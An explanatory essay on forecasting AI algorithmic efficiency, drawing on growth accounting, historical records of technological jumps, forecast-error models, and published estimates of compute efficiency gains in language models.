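The formula for long-run growth in output per worker is TFP growth divided by one minus capital's share of income. If capital receives half of income, TFP growth of 0.2% a year supports growth in output per worker of 0.4%, and TFP growth of 2.2% supports 4.4%. Two careful studies of the same small economy, over much the same years, therefore lead to very different forecasts.

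Growth did slow in both Singapore and South Korea. By official figures, Singapore's growth fell from 8.5% a year between 1966 and 1990 to roughly 6% from 1995 to 2010 and 4% from 2011 to 2019. South Korea's growth fell from 8.5% a year to between 5% and 6% from 1995 to 2010. These totals don't settle the dispute over Singapore's TFP, since the country also admitted large numbers of foreign workers. Simon reports that Easterly and Fischer expected Soviet-style stagnation in other countries that had relied on extensive growth, but South Korea's slowdown was much milder.

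In 1997 foreign lenders pulled their money out of several Asian countries, currencies collapsed, and South Korea's output fell about 5% the next year before rebounding. The crisis made Krugman's article, published three years earlier, look prophetic, even though diminishing returns to machinery don't cause a run on a currency. The timing of the downturn depended heavily on the withdrawal of foreign loans, which the growth accounts didn't cover.

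Krugman's discussion of Japan and China includes a harder test of his argument. Japan had combined fast input growth with fast efficiency growth, so by the logic of the accounts its growth should have been more secure. Its output grew 8.9% a year in the decade to 1973, and extrapolation put it ahead of the United States in income per head by 1985. Instead, despite the large residual, Japan slowed severely. Output per head grew only 3% a year between 1973 and 1992, and income per head had reached only 83% of the American level by 1992.

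The evidence on China was more ambiguous. Productivity had risen a lot since 1978, when market reforms began, but measured from 1964, growth seemed to come mostly from added inputs. Krugman thought 7% annual growth was more realistic than 10%. China then grew about 10% a year until 2010, according to official figures, which he had good reason to distrust. By those figures, a forecast cut in 1994 because growth seemed to depend on inputs would have been too low until at least 2010.

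### Surges that the inputs did not announce

Forecasters can also miss growth that speeds up. The British Industrial Revolution is a weaker example of this than it seems, because the national accounts show no sudden break. Britain acquired the spinning jenny, the water frame and James Watt's improved steam engine within a few years of each other in the 1760s, but N. F. R. Crafts and C. K. Harley, in *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992), put TFP growth at only about 0.1% a year between 1760 and 1801. It rose to about 0.35% a year in the next three decades and about 0.8% between 1831 and 1860.

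National productivity growth stayed low largely because the fast-improving industries were small. An industry that makes up 5% of the economy and raises its productivity 4% a year adds only 0.2 points to national productivity growth. Cotton spinning changed radically while most people still worked on farms, in workshops or as servants. The economic historian Peter Temin objected in 1997 that Britain was also exporting many other kinds of manufactured goods, which suggests that improvement was more widespread than Crafts and Harley allowed. Even so, the great inventions showed up in the national residual decades late, and nothing in the growth of capital and labour before 1760 pointed to them.

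Electricity took about as long to affect American factories. Paul David wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) in response to complaints that computers were everywhere but had not raised productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century and did not pass one half until around 1920. In the 1920s, TFP growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher than in the previous decade. David calculated that the growth in electric motors could account statistically for roughly half of this acceleration.

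The delay had practical causes. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine, through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some energy but changed little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few owners would scrap a working factory to do this, so the new layout spread as old plants wore out and new ones went up.

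A forecaster in 1910 could have followed the spread of motors with ordinary statistics and guessed that a change was coming, but past productivity growth would not have shown how large the change would be or that so much of it would arrive in the 1920s. The example also shows that inputs and efficiency can be hard to separate. When a better method requires new buildings and machines, the pace of investment helps determine how quickly productivity rises. Ofer describes a version of this problem for Soviet planners. If new technology reached the economy inside new equipment, cutting wasteful investment could also slow technical progress.

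When American productivity growth revived in the 1990s, economists already had modern growth accounts and were looking for an effect from computers. Labour productivity had grown slowly since 1973. In 1994, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, both at the Federal Reserve, had concluded that computers contributed little to growth because they were still a tiny part of the country's capital. That was correct for the years they studied. But growth in output per hour rose from about 1.5% a year in the first half of the decade to about 2.5% in the second. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to making and using information technology.

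Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh reached a broadly similar result in *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000). They stressed that computer prices began to fall faster after 1995. Chip makers had become more productive, which appears in the accounts as TFP growth. Other companies then bought more computers because they were cheaper, which appears as capital growth. Part of the surge therefore showed up in an input, but that input grew because of an efficiency gain elsewhere. Extrapolating computer investment from the early 1990s would have missed the faster productivity growth in chip making that made the later investment worthwhile.

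Official forecasters raised their estimates of long-run American growth only after several years of unexpectedly good figures. They had good reason to wait, since measured productivity also jumps in ordinary booms. The faster growth faded after about a decade, and growth accounts had not predicted when it would start or end.

### Testing the asymmetry

Across these cases, growth accounts were more useful for anticipating slowdowns than surges. This makes sense because forecasters can see how close some inputs are to their limits. A country cannot employ more than all its adults or invest more than all its output. Nobody knows of a similar limit on ideas, or when new ones will arrive. AI developers also face a limit on inputs, since no company can have more than 100% of the world's computing power.

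Still, even the accounts' warnings of slowdown are less impressive than they first appear. The first Soviet slowdown came from the residual while inputs kept growing. Japan slowed down without the supposed warning sign, and China kept growing for many years with the sign at least partly present. A forecaster who ignored inputs and assumed that unusually fast growth fades would have done about as well on the Soviet Union, Singapore and South Korea, and better on Japan. The accounts would improve on that rule only if they could distinguish fast growers about to slow down from the rest, and Japan and China suggest that they do this poorly.

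There are also too few cases to establish how often such warnings are right. Even if the Soviet Union, Singapore and South Korea all count as successes, a method that was right only 37% of the time would get three out of three about 5% of the time, so these results can't rule out a fairly poor method. The cases aren't independent either, since Singapore and South Korea went through the same regional crisis. Historians study the Soviet Union and the Industrial Revolution because something dramatic happened there, so these cases are a bad guide to how often growth surges or collapses in an ordinary decade.

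National accounts also add up thousands of products and firms, so even a large jump in one industry barely changes the total. The gradual rise in British TFP is compatible with a sudden change in cotton spinning. Training a large AI model is much more like spinning cotton than like running the British economy, because a small number of developers use closely related methods and can adopt a better one quickly. The smoothness of national productivity is therefore weak evidence that AI efficiency will also improve smoothly.

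## How often technologies and algorithms improve in jumps

Records for single technologies, such as the longest bridge span or the price of a solar panel, are better evidence of how often abrupt improvements happen than national productivity is. Some researchers have counted the jumps in these records. Others have tested how well simple extrapolation would have predicted prices, which also shows how large an error forecasters should expect.

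### Jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas, from ship size to superconductors. Its researchers started with developments that might have been abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and looked for data on a quantity each should have affected. They extended the earlier record as a straight line or an exponential curve and compared each new record with it. They measured a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Since early data are often sparse, they also judged whether each jump clearly broke with the past trend, and called it robust if it did.

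Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. Ten events caused the 14 robust jumps of at least a century, which occurred in 12 of the trends. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

Twelve out of 38, or 32%, is almost certainly too high a rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends it suspected of containing jumps. Discover reported that the project was offering $50 to $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts calls its result a loose upper bound, although it studied some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps there. The cases also overlap, since four of the ten events come from three closely related trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

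The estimated chance of a jump depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, which implies a chance of about 1% in a decade. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, which implies a chance of about 13% in a decade for a trend with one new data point a year. The two estimates differ so much because some of the series cover centuries with only a few data points.

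A jump equal to several centuries of earlier progress can also be a fairly small multiple if that progress was slow. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. For six of them, the size of the improvement is clear enough to convert into years of progress at 3x a year, the illustrative rate for AI efficiency.

| Event | Improvement on the previous record | Years of earlier progress | Years at 3x a year |
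|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 4.8x in height | over 1,000 | 1.4 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | about 5x in weight | about 400 | 1.5 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | about 4x in speed | 351 | 1.3 |
| First nuclear weapons | about 2,250x in energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 | 7.0 |
| First intercontinental missile | about 35x in travel time | about 500 | 3.2 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | about 3x in temperature | 140 | 1.0 |

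Apart from nuclear weapons, jumps as large as these famous ones would put AI efficiency one to about three years ahead of trend. That is far less than a century, but it could still decide a race between two companies.

### Which jumps gave warning

Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but their speed did not affect the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Several years of gradual improvement therefore appeared in the record as a single jump.

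The missile jump had a similar cause. Ballistic missiles fly unpowered for most of the way, so one must start out at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft then in service. Grace argues that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted the jump. In AI, a training method that does badly in small runs but improves more with added compute could overtake other methods in the same way, and a developer who tested it at several scales might be able to predict this.

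Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. Nothing in that trend suggested that nuclear weapons would be 4,500 times as powerful. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. To anyone who knew it, that budget was a better clue than the trend in explosives, though it didn't prove that the bomb would work. In superconductors, even theory was misleading, because physicists wrongly thought it ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin.

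Forecasters should also be wary of assuming that progress will return to its old rate after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose 0.41 kelvin a year before a jump and 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

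### Algorithms on paper and in use

Software might improve in jumps more often than ships or bridges, because nobody has to build a factory to use a better algorithm. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. The algorithms in a family all solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. For example, going from n² steps to n steps reduces the work for a million items from a trillion steps to a million.

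The maximum subarray problem asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first solution, in 1977, took about n³ steps. Within two years researchers had cut this to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane cut it to n. For a list of a million numbers, these cuts were gains of about 1,000,000x, 50,000x and 20x, or a trillionfold in five years. Progress then stopped, since any solution has to read every number at least once. Computing Community Consortium (2024) reports a hardware gain of about 30,000x over 30 years, equivalent to a steady 41% a year.

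Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, because a new algorithm escaped exponential growth in the number of steps. For the rest, a lot depends on the size of the problem:

| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement, % a year |
|---|---|---|
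| 1 thousand | 18% | 6 |
| 1 million | 30% | 15 |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28 |

The improvements behind these averages came at very uneven intervals. An algorithm family averaged only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. In a typical year, an algorithm that took n³ steps had a 1.55% chance of being replaced by one that took n². Sherry and Thompson contrast these large, infrequent steps with the smooth progress of hardware.

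Some of the unevenness comes from Sherry and Thompson's method. They don't count an algorithm that halves the number of steps at every problem size as an improvement, so a family of algorithms could get a little faster every year and still look stagnant. The first algorithm in a family is also often a brute-force solution, which makes later gains look bigger than they were for people solving real problems. Some improvements are only theoretical. As far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had ever implemented the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices, because its fixed overhead is enormous. But they checked for such overhead in 65% of the families and found that this case was an exception.

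In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) studied working programs: logic solvers, chess and Go programs, factoring, physics simulations, optimisation software and machine learning. She subtracted the approximate contribution of hardware from total progress and estimated that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Most of the progress curves were fairly smooth from year to year. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, perhaps half of them from better hardware.

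The logic solvers' performance in competitions rose 5% to 15% a year, but Grace found that progress on individual problems varied widely, so a smooth average can hide uneven steps. Some of her other evidence is less reliable. Solvers for one kind of optimisation problem roughly doubled in speed every year, but people had highlighted that problem because it was improving so fast. The machine learning results also stop in 2013, and AI Impacts notes that the field sped up afterwards.

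One explanation for why algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, given in Overcoming Bias' *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, is that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore without more computing power. If so, growth in compute would help predict future efficiency gains, at least on average.

### Time or production

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested whether an input-like quantity predicts progress better than the calendar does. They had cost and production data for 62 technologies, in series of 10 to 39 years, and compared several rules, including:

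- Moore's law, generalised: cost = B·e^(−at)
- Wright's law: cost = B·x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total number of units ever produced, and B, a and w are constants fitted to each technology. Under Moore's law, costs fall at the same rate whatever producers do, while under Wright's law they fall because producers learn from making more. For each past year, the researchers fitted the rules to earlier data only and forecast the later costs.

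Wright's law forecast only slightly better than Moore's law, because production usually grew exponentially too. If x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law turns into Moore's law with a = w·g, and the two forecasts coincide. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and in most cases both laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Nagy and colleagues also tried a rule that combined time and production, which fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

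The difference between Wright's law and Moore's law would matter in AI if compute growth slowed. Suppose cumulative production is the total compute ever used for training, and that this total has grown 5x a year while efficiency has grown 3x a year. The exponent in Wright's law is then w = log 3 / log 5 ≈ 0.68. If growth in total compute fell to 2x a year, Wright's law would predict efficiency growth of only 1.6x a year, while Moore's law would still predict 3x. The data on the 62 technologies can't show which law is right, because they include too few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially.

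### The size of the error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the calendar alone and asked how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year, log cost (y) changes by a constant trend (μ) plus a random shock (n) with standard deviation s. The shocks are permanent, so one that lowers cost also lowers the starting point for every later year. The forecaster estimates μ from the average change over the last m years and extends it t years ahead.

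The forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks accumulate over t years, which adds a variance of s²t. The estimated trend is also off by a random amount with variance s²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake t times, which adds s²t²/m. Together,

variance = s²(t + t²/m)

The same formula works for efficiency, which trends up instead of down. Suppose efficiency has grown 3x a year for ten years with s = 0.3, so that growth in most years was between 2.2x and 4.1x. The central forecast for the next five years is 3⁵ = 243x. The variance is 0.09 × (5 + 25/10) = 0.675, so the standard deviation is 0.82. Since e^0.82 ≈ 2.27, the one-standard-deviation range is 243/2.27 to 243 × 2.27, or about 107x to 553x. New shocks account for two-thirds of the variance. In a forecast more than ten years ahead, uncertainty about the trend would account for most of it.

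Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only the latest five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good years tended to follow good years. Their correction for this widens the range in the example to about 83x to 707x. They also account for s being an estimate, which makes large errors somewhat more likely.

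More importantly, s = 0.3 is probably too low. Technologies in the data that improved faster also improved more erratically, with s equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly trend in logarithms. For a trend of 3x a year, that gives s ≈ 0.85, and the range becomes 23x to about 2,500x. Even this estimate extrapolates beyond the data, because the fastest technology in the set, DNA sequencing, improved only about 2.3x a year.

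Wide ranges may still be better than the alternatives. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* criticises the record of MIT's magazine *Technology Review* in picking breakthroughs and suggests that tracking technologies' steady improvement might work better.

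### Adding rare jumps

The basic formula assumes that shocks follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which very large shocks practically never happen. With s = 0.3, the chance of an extra tenfold gain in a given year is less than one in 100 trillion. AI Impacts' list makes those odds implausible.

If every year instead had a 5% chance of a tenfold jump on top of the ordinary 3x growth, the chance of at least one jump in five years would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This scenario is an illustration, not an estimate. A single jump would raise the central result to 2,430x, which is above the original two-standard-deviation range of 47x to 1,257x.

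A forecaster could account for jumps by raising s to about 0.58, which would widen the one-standard-deviation range from a factor of 2.27 in each direction to a factor of five. But this range would be too wide if no jump occurred, and it would extend as far down as up even though every jump is upward. The forecaster also may not know that s needs raising, because if jumps have a 5% chance of occurring each year, 60% of ten-year records would contain none.

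Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that large errors were more common than their model predicts. But their 53 series contain only about 1,000 years of data in total, so at AI Impacts' rate of 0.001 a year, we would expect about one large jump in the whole set. Their result is good evidence against frequent jumps but little evidence about rare ones.

### Applying the records to AI

The quantities AI forecasters care about may be less prone to jumps than most of the trends AI Impacts studied. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each of at least ten years' progress. The six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as chess ratings, had two such jumps between them, neither large. Six trends is a very small sample, but AI developers also care a great deal about the compute needed for a given performance, so they have probably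 already found most of the easy gains.

AI efficiency also depends on many components, including network design, data and the training method. As with the logic solvers, uneven progress on the components can add up to smooth overall progress. A change in one component would produce a visible jump only if it were very large or improved the others too.

Prices are a poorer guide to how fast a jump would spread. The price of a solar panel depends on factories and materials, which take time to change, while an AI developer can use a new training method in its next run. Sherry and Thompson's results aren't a direct guide either, because they studied only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which training a neural network doesn't do.

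The noise in a trend gives some evidence of the size of the steps behind it. Growth of 3x a year with s = 0.3 would require about 13 equal improvements a year, arriving at random and each worth about 8.5%. If the same growth came from 81-fold jumps once every four years on average, s would be about 2.2. But estimating s for AI requires accurate estimates of each model's compute, and estimates based on test scores are off by 2.2x on average, or 0.79 in natural logarithms. Errors of that size could easily hide the difference between a year of small improvements and a year with a twofold jump.

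## Efficiency gains estimated from records of past AI models

Researchers estimate AI efficiency from lists of past models, since no statistics office publishes a figure for it. For each model, they need the release date, the amount of training compute and a score on some test. Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes two ways of using such a list. One is to pick a score and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. The other is to fit an equation that relates scores to compute and time, and attribute whatever compute doesn't explain to efficiency, much as Solow did with economic output and capital.

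### Lines through models with equal scores

Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt popular open-source successors to AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, and measured how much compute each needed to match it. The compute required fell 44x between 2012 and 2019, which is about 1.7x a year, or a halving every 15 months. Ho and colleagues cite this result as one of the few earlier measurements of this kind.

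Hernandez and Brown knew the compute exactly because they did the training themselves. But matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and the estimated efficiency gain depends on the target. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu note in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that with a more demanding target score, algorithms explain almost all of the improvement, because older designs might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach it.

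MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the method to language models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper uses an index of test scores from the company Artificial Analysis. For each score level, it selects every model that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through those models. A subjectively weighted average of the slopes implies that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls about 60x a year, halving every two months. The median slope gives 16x. The paper forecasts 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

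These are rates of catch-up progress, so distillation from larger models may account for some of the speed. The trend lines are also based on very few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their results on 38 tests, includes a similar check. It found that the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell by between 2x and 400x a year, depending on the level, with a median of about 10x. The paper also warns that the method easily goes wrong. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold fall in one month to a full year would give a fall of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

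Such lines are likely to be too steep, even when they look sensible. Each new point has to beat the previous record for low compute, so a model is more likely to be included if its compute has been underestimated. The line also starts with the first model to reach the level, and its developer may have used compute wastefully in the hurry to be first.

Comparing two models trained with equal compute avoids the search for records. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI used the scores of older GPT models to estimate how much extra compute the improvement would once have required, and got an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x per year. This figure is more believable, although it comes from one pair of models and one exam.

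### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues used models at every level of performance at once. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with losses on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which methods improve over time:

L = (A/N^α) · e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) · e^(−qt)

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and p and q are the rates at which the two kinds of error fall when model size and dataset size stay fixed. The preferred version leaves out E, the error that no model can remove, because the data gave a poor estimate of it.

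To turn q into a rate of data efficiency, the researchers divide it by β, the exponent that measures how much extra data helps. If the data term falls 2% a year with no increase in data, achieving the same fall by adding data would take about 65% more data every year if β is 0.04, but about 6% more if β is 0.37. The same improvement in loss can therefore mean rapid or slow efficiency growth, depending on an exponent that the researchers have to estimate from the same records.

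Their main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.4x). They tried about 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6x to 256x a year.

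Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000x. Ho and colleagues caution that their dataset contains no direct evidence of a gain of even 10,000x. Few early researchers trained models large enough for this comparison.

### How the Shapley split works

Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute, and efficiency accounts for 42%. These shares don't apply to the improvement in the models' predictions. The equation is nonlinear, so the improvement from better methods depends on how much compute a developer already has.

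The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each change's credit over every order in which the changes could have happened. Suppose an old model has an error of 10. More compute alone would cut the error to 4, better methods alone would cut it to 8, and both together would cut it to 3. If compute comes first, it gets credit for 6 points and methods get 1. If methods come first, they get 2 points and compute gets 5. The averages are 5.5 points for compute and 1.5 for methods, so compute gets 79% of the credit.

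Ho and colleagues did this with four changes: larger models, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. Some of their results follow, with the two kinds of efficiency added together.

| Earlier and later model | Larger model | More data | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
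| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 18.9% |

Scaling accounts for roughly 60% to 95% of the improvement across all the pairs they compared. They report that Erdil and Besiroglu had attributed a larger share of the improvement in image recognition to algorithms, between 25% and 70%.

Efficiency accounts for only a small share of the improvement between the Transformer and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no clear fall in the rate of efficiency gains after 2018, and think faster growth in compute spending is a more likely explanation than a slowdown in innovation. A Shapley share divides a particular improvement among its causes, so the share for efficiency can shrink while efficiency grows as quickly as before, which is why a forecaster needs the rate of efficiency gains.

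### When better developers use less compute

The equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this assumption is hard to believe and can bias the result in either direction, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are.

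A small example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose a model's score rises by one point whenever its effective compute doubles. Developer A's methods are twice as efficient as developer B's, but A trains on 4 units of compute and B on 16. A therefore has 8 units of effective compute and scores 3, while B has 16 and scores 4. The next year, both quadruple their compute and double their efficiency, so their scores rise to 6 and 7.

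B used four times as much compute as A and scored only one point more, so an analyst who assumes their methods were equally good will conclude that each doubling of compute adds half a point. When compute quadruples the next year and the score rises by three points, the analyst attributes one point to compute and two to better methods. At half a point per doubling, those two points correspond to four doublings of efficiency, so the analyst estimates a 16x gain when the true gain was 2x.

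Now suppose A, with the better methods, uses 16 units of compute and B uses 4. Their scores in the first year are 5 and 2, so two doublings of compute seem to add three points. Compute appears to explain the next year's entire rise, so the analyst concludes that efficiency didn't improve.

Whitfill gives reasons why developers with better methods might use either less data or more. If Anthropic's methods were good enough to beat xAI's best model with a modest dataset, Anthropic would have less need for a large one. But companies with the largest datasets also tend to have strong engineering. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. A true gain of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when better methods went with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and at 16.5% when they went with more (0.5). The exact figures depend heavily on how much developers'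 methods are assumed to differ.

Experiments that hold the methods fixed give an exponent on data, β, of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Whitfill points out that if selection bias explains the difference, Ho and colleagues have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Applying that correction to their whole estimate would reduce it from 2.7x a year to about 1.1x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Even so, the possible error is large enough to be a good reason not to rely on the regression alone.

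### The Solow residual for AI

Researchers can avoid this bias by estimating the effect of compute from a single family of models, trained by one developer at several sizes with the same recipe. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this method to study the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

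They assume that the time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, with A for efficiency and C for training compute:

Y = F(A·C)

Let ε be the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to compute when methods stay the same. A 1% rise in efficiency has the same effect as a 1% rise in compute, so

gY = ε · (gC + gA)

and therefore

gA = gY/ε − gC

Efficiency growth equals performance growth divided by the elasticity, minus compute growth. The division converts performance growth into the compute growth that could have produced it, and the subtraction removes the compute growth that actually happened.

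Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months, compute grows 4.5x a year and the elasticity is 0.454. In natural logarithms, the time horizon grows 1.19 a year and compute grows 1.50. Then gA = 1.19/0.454 − 1.50 ≈ 1.11, so efficiency grows about 3x a year. The estimate from the same records would be 6.6x with an elasticity of 0.35 and 1.6x with an elasticity of 0.6.

The correspondence with growth accounting is close:

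| Solow's equation | AI equation |
|---|---|
| Growth of real output | Growth of the time horizon |
| Growth of capital and labour | Growth of training compute |
| Income shares, used as elasticities | Elasticity measured within families of models |
| Residual: growth in output from the same inputs | Residual: growth in efficiency, as compute saved for the same performance |

Multiplying the AI equation by ε gives ε·gA = gY − ε·gC, which is Solow's subtraction with compute as the only input. Solow's residual is in units of output, and dividing it by ε converts it to units of compute. Unlike output in national accounts, points on a capability scale have no natural size, and dividing by ε also removes this difficulty. For example, replacing the time horizon with its square would double both gY and ε and leave gA unchanged.

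Whitfill and colleagues' data give an efficiency growth rate of gA = 1.265, or about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.9x to 37x. The elasticity comes from only two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred the time horizons of most of those models from other tests. A straight line fits well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the trend flattens slightly at the highest compute levels. If the elasticity is lower for the largest models, the formula has been understating efficiency growth at the frontier.

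*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses essentially the same method to reach a central estimate of about 6x a year. Within three Llama families, capability rises by an average of 0.168 units when the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1. At the frontier, capability rises 0.297 units a year beyond what compute accounts for, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year. The estimate depends heavily on the family, averaging 4x for Llama 2 and 20x for Llama 3.1, and the families' separate intervals run from 1x to 50x.

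The paper also estimates the value of compute from all models together, ignoring families and not allowing for time, which gives an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year at the capability frontier. This estimate attributes to compute much of the improvement that came from better methods, because compute grew as methods improved. A regression on compute and time together gives about 20x a year from largely the same data.

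### Efficiency measured from falling prices

Prices offer another way to calculate the residual, as in national accounts. The dual method calculates productivity growth as the growth of input prices minus the growth of output prices. For AI, the input price could be the cost per hardware operation, and the output price could be what a customer pays for a model to reach a certain score on a test.

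Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) have the necessary data in *The Price of Progress*, though they don't describe their work in these terms. They combined price records from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used to complete a test. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of achieving a given score fell roughly 5x to 10x a year.

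Price cuts can come from competition as well as from technology. In Singapore, profits above the normal return on capital had distorted the dual estimate of productivity. To limit this problem, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so that no company can charge much more than the cost of running them. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the price of a given score from these models fell 4.6x a year. Hardware costs fell 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. In natural logarithms,

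gA = −0.36 − (−1.53) = 1.17

which is 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 6.8x. If performance per dollar instead rose 30% a year, as the title of the underlying data note has it, the result would be 3.5x.

The figure for competition mathematics is also about 3.3x. But both estimates are sensitive to the choice of models. Including all open-weight models, instead of only those with the best combinations of price and score, lowers the science estimate to 0.85x, which means no measurable progress. Among all developers' models, the price of reaching the highest science scores fell about 31x a year, compared with 1.7x for the lowest.

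The 3.2x estimate doesn't confirm the 2.7x that Ho and colleagues found, because it is based on prices, which reflect the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. A developer can make a small model better by training it for much longer than usual, which makes good answers cheaper but uses more training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model by about a factor of ten. The similarity between the two results could therefore be partly luck.

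### Inputs and scores that the records miss

Like Solow's residual, the AI residual includes the effect of any uncounted input. Models that reason at length before answering use more compute on each question, which is not part of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models on their tests rose 3x to 18x each year. Among models with the best combinations of price and score, holding the price fixed cut the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond by almost half. The effect was smaller for mathematics and software engineering. Someone who counted only training compute would attribute the whole improvement to efficiency.

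Post-training causes a similar problem. Ho and colleagues deliberately left it out, so their estimate excludes much of what developers have worked on since 2023. Time horizons and recent test scores include its effects, but Anson Ho says there is too little public information about post-training compute to establish a trend. If developers have increased post-training compute faster than analysts realise, some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from unrecorded compute.

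Even for pre-training, the records have large gaps. Ho and colleagues found more than 400 models but could use only about 60% of them, and the data are sparse before 2017. For recent years, analysts have inferred some of the leading companies' compute from test scores, which makes the residual partly circular.

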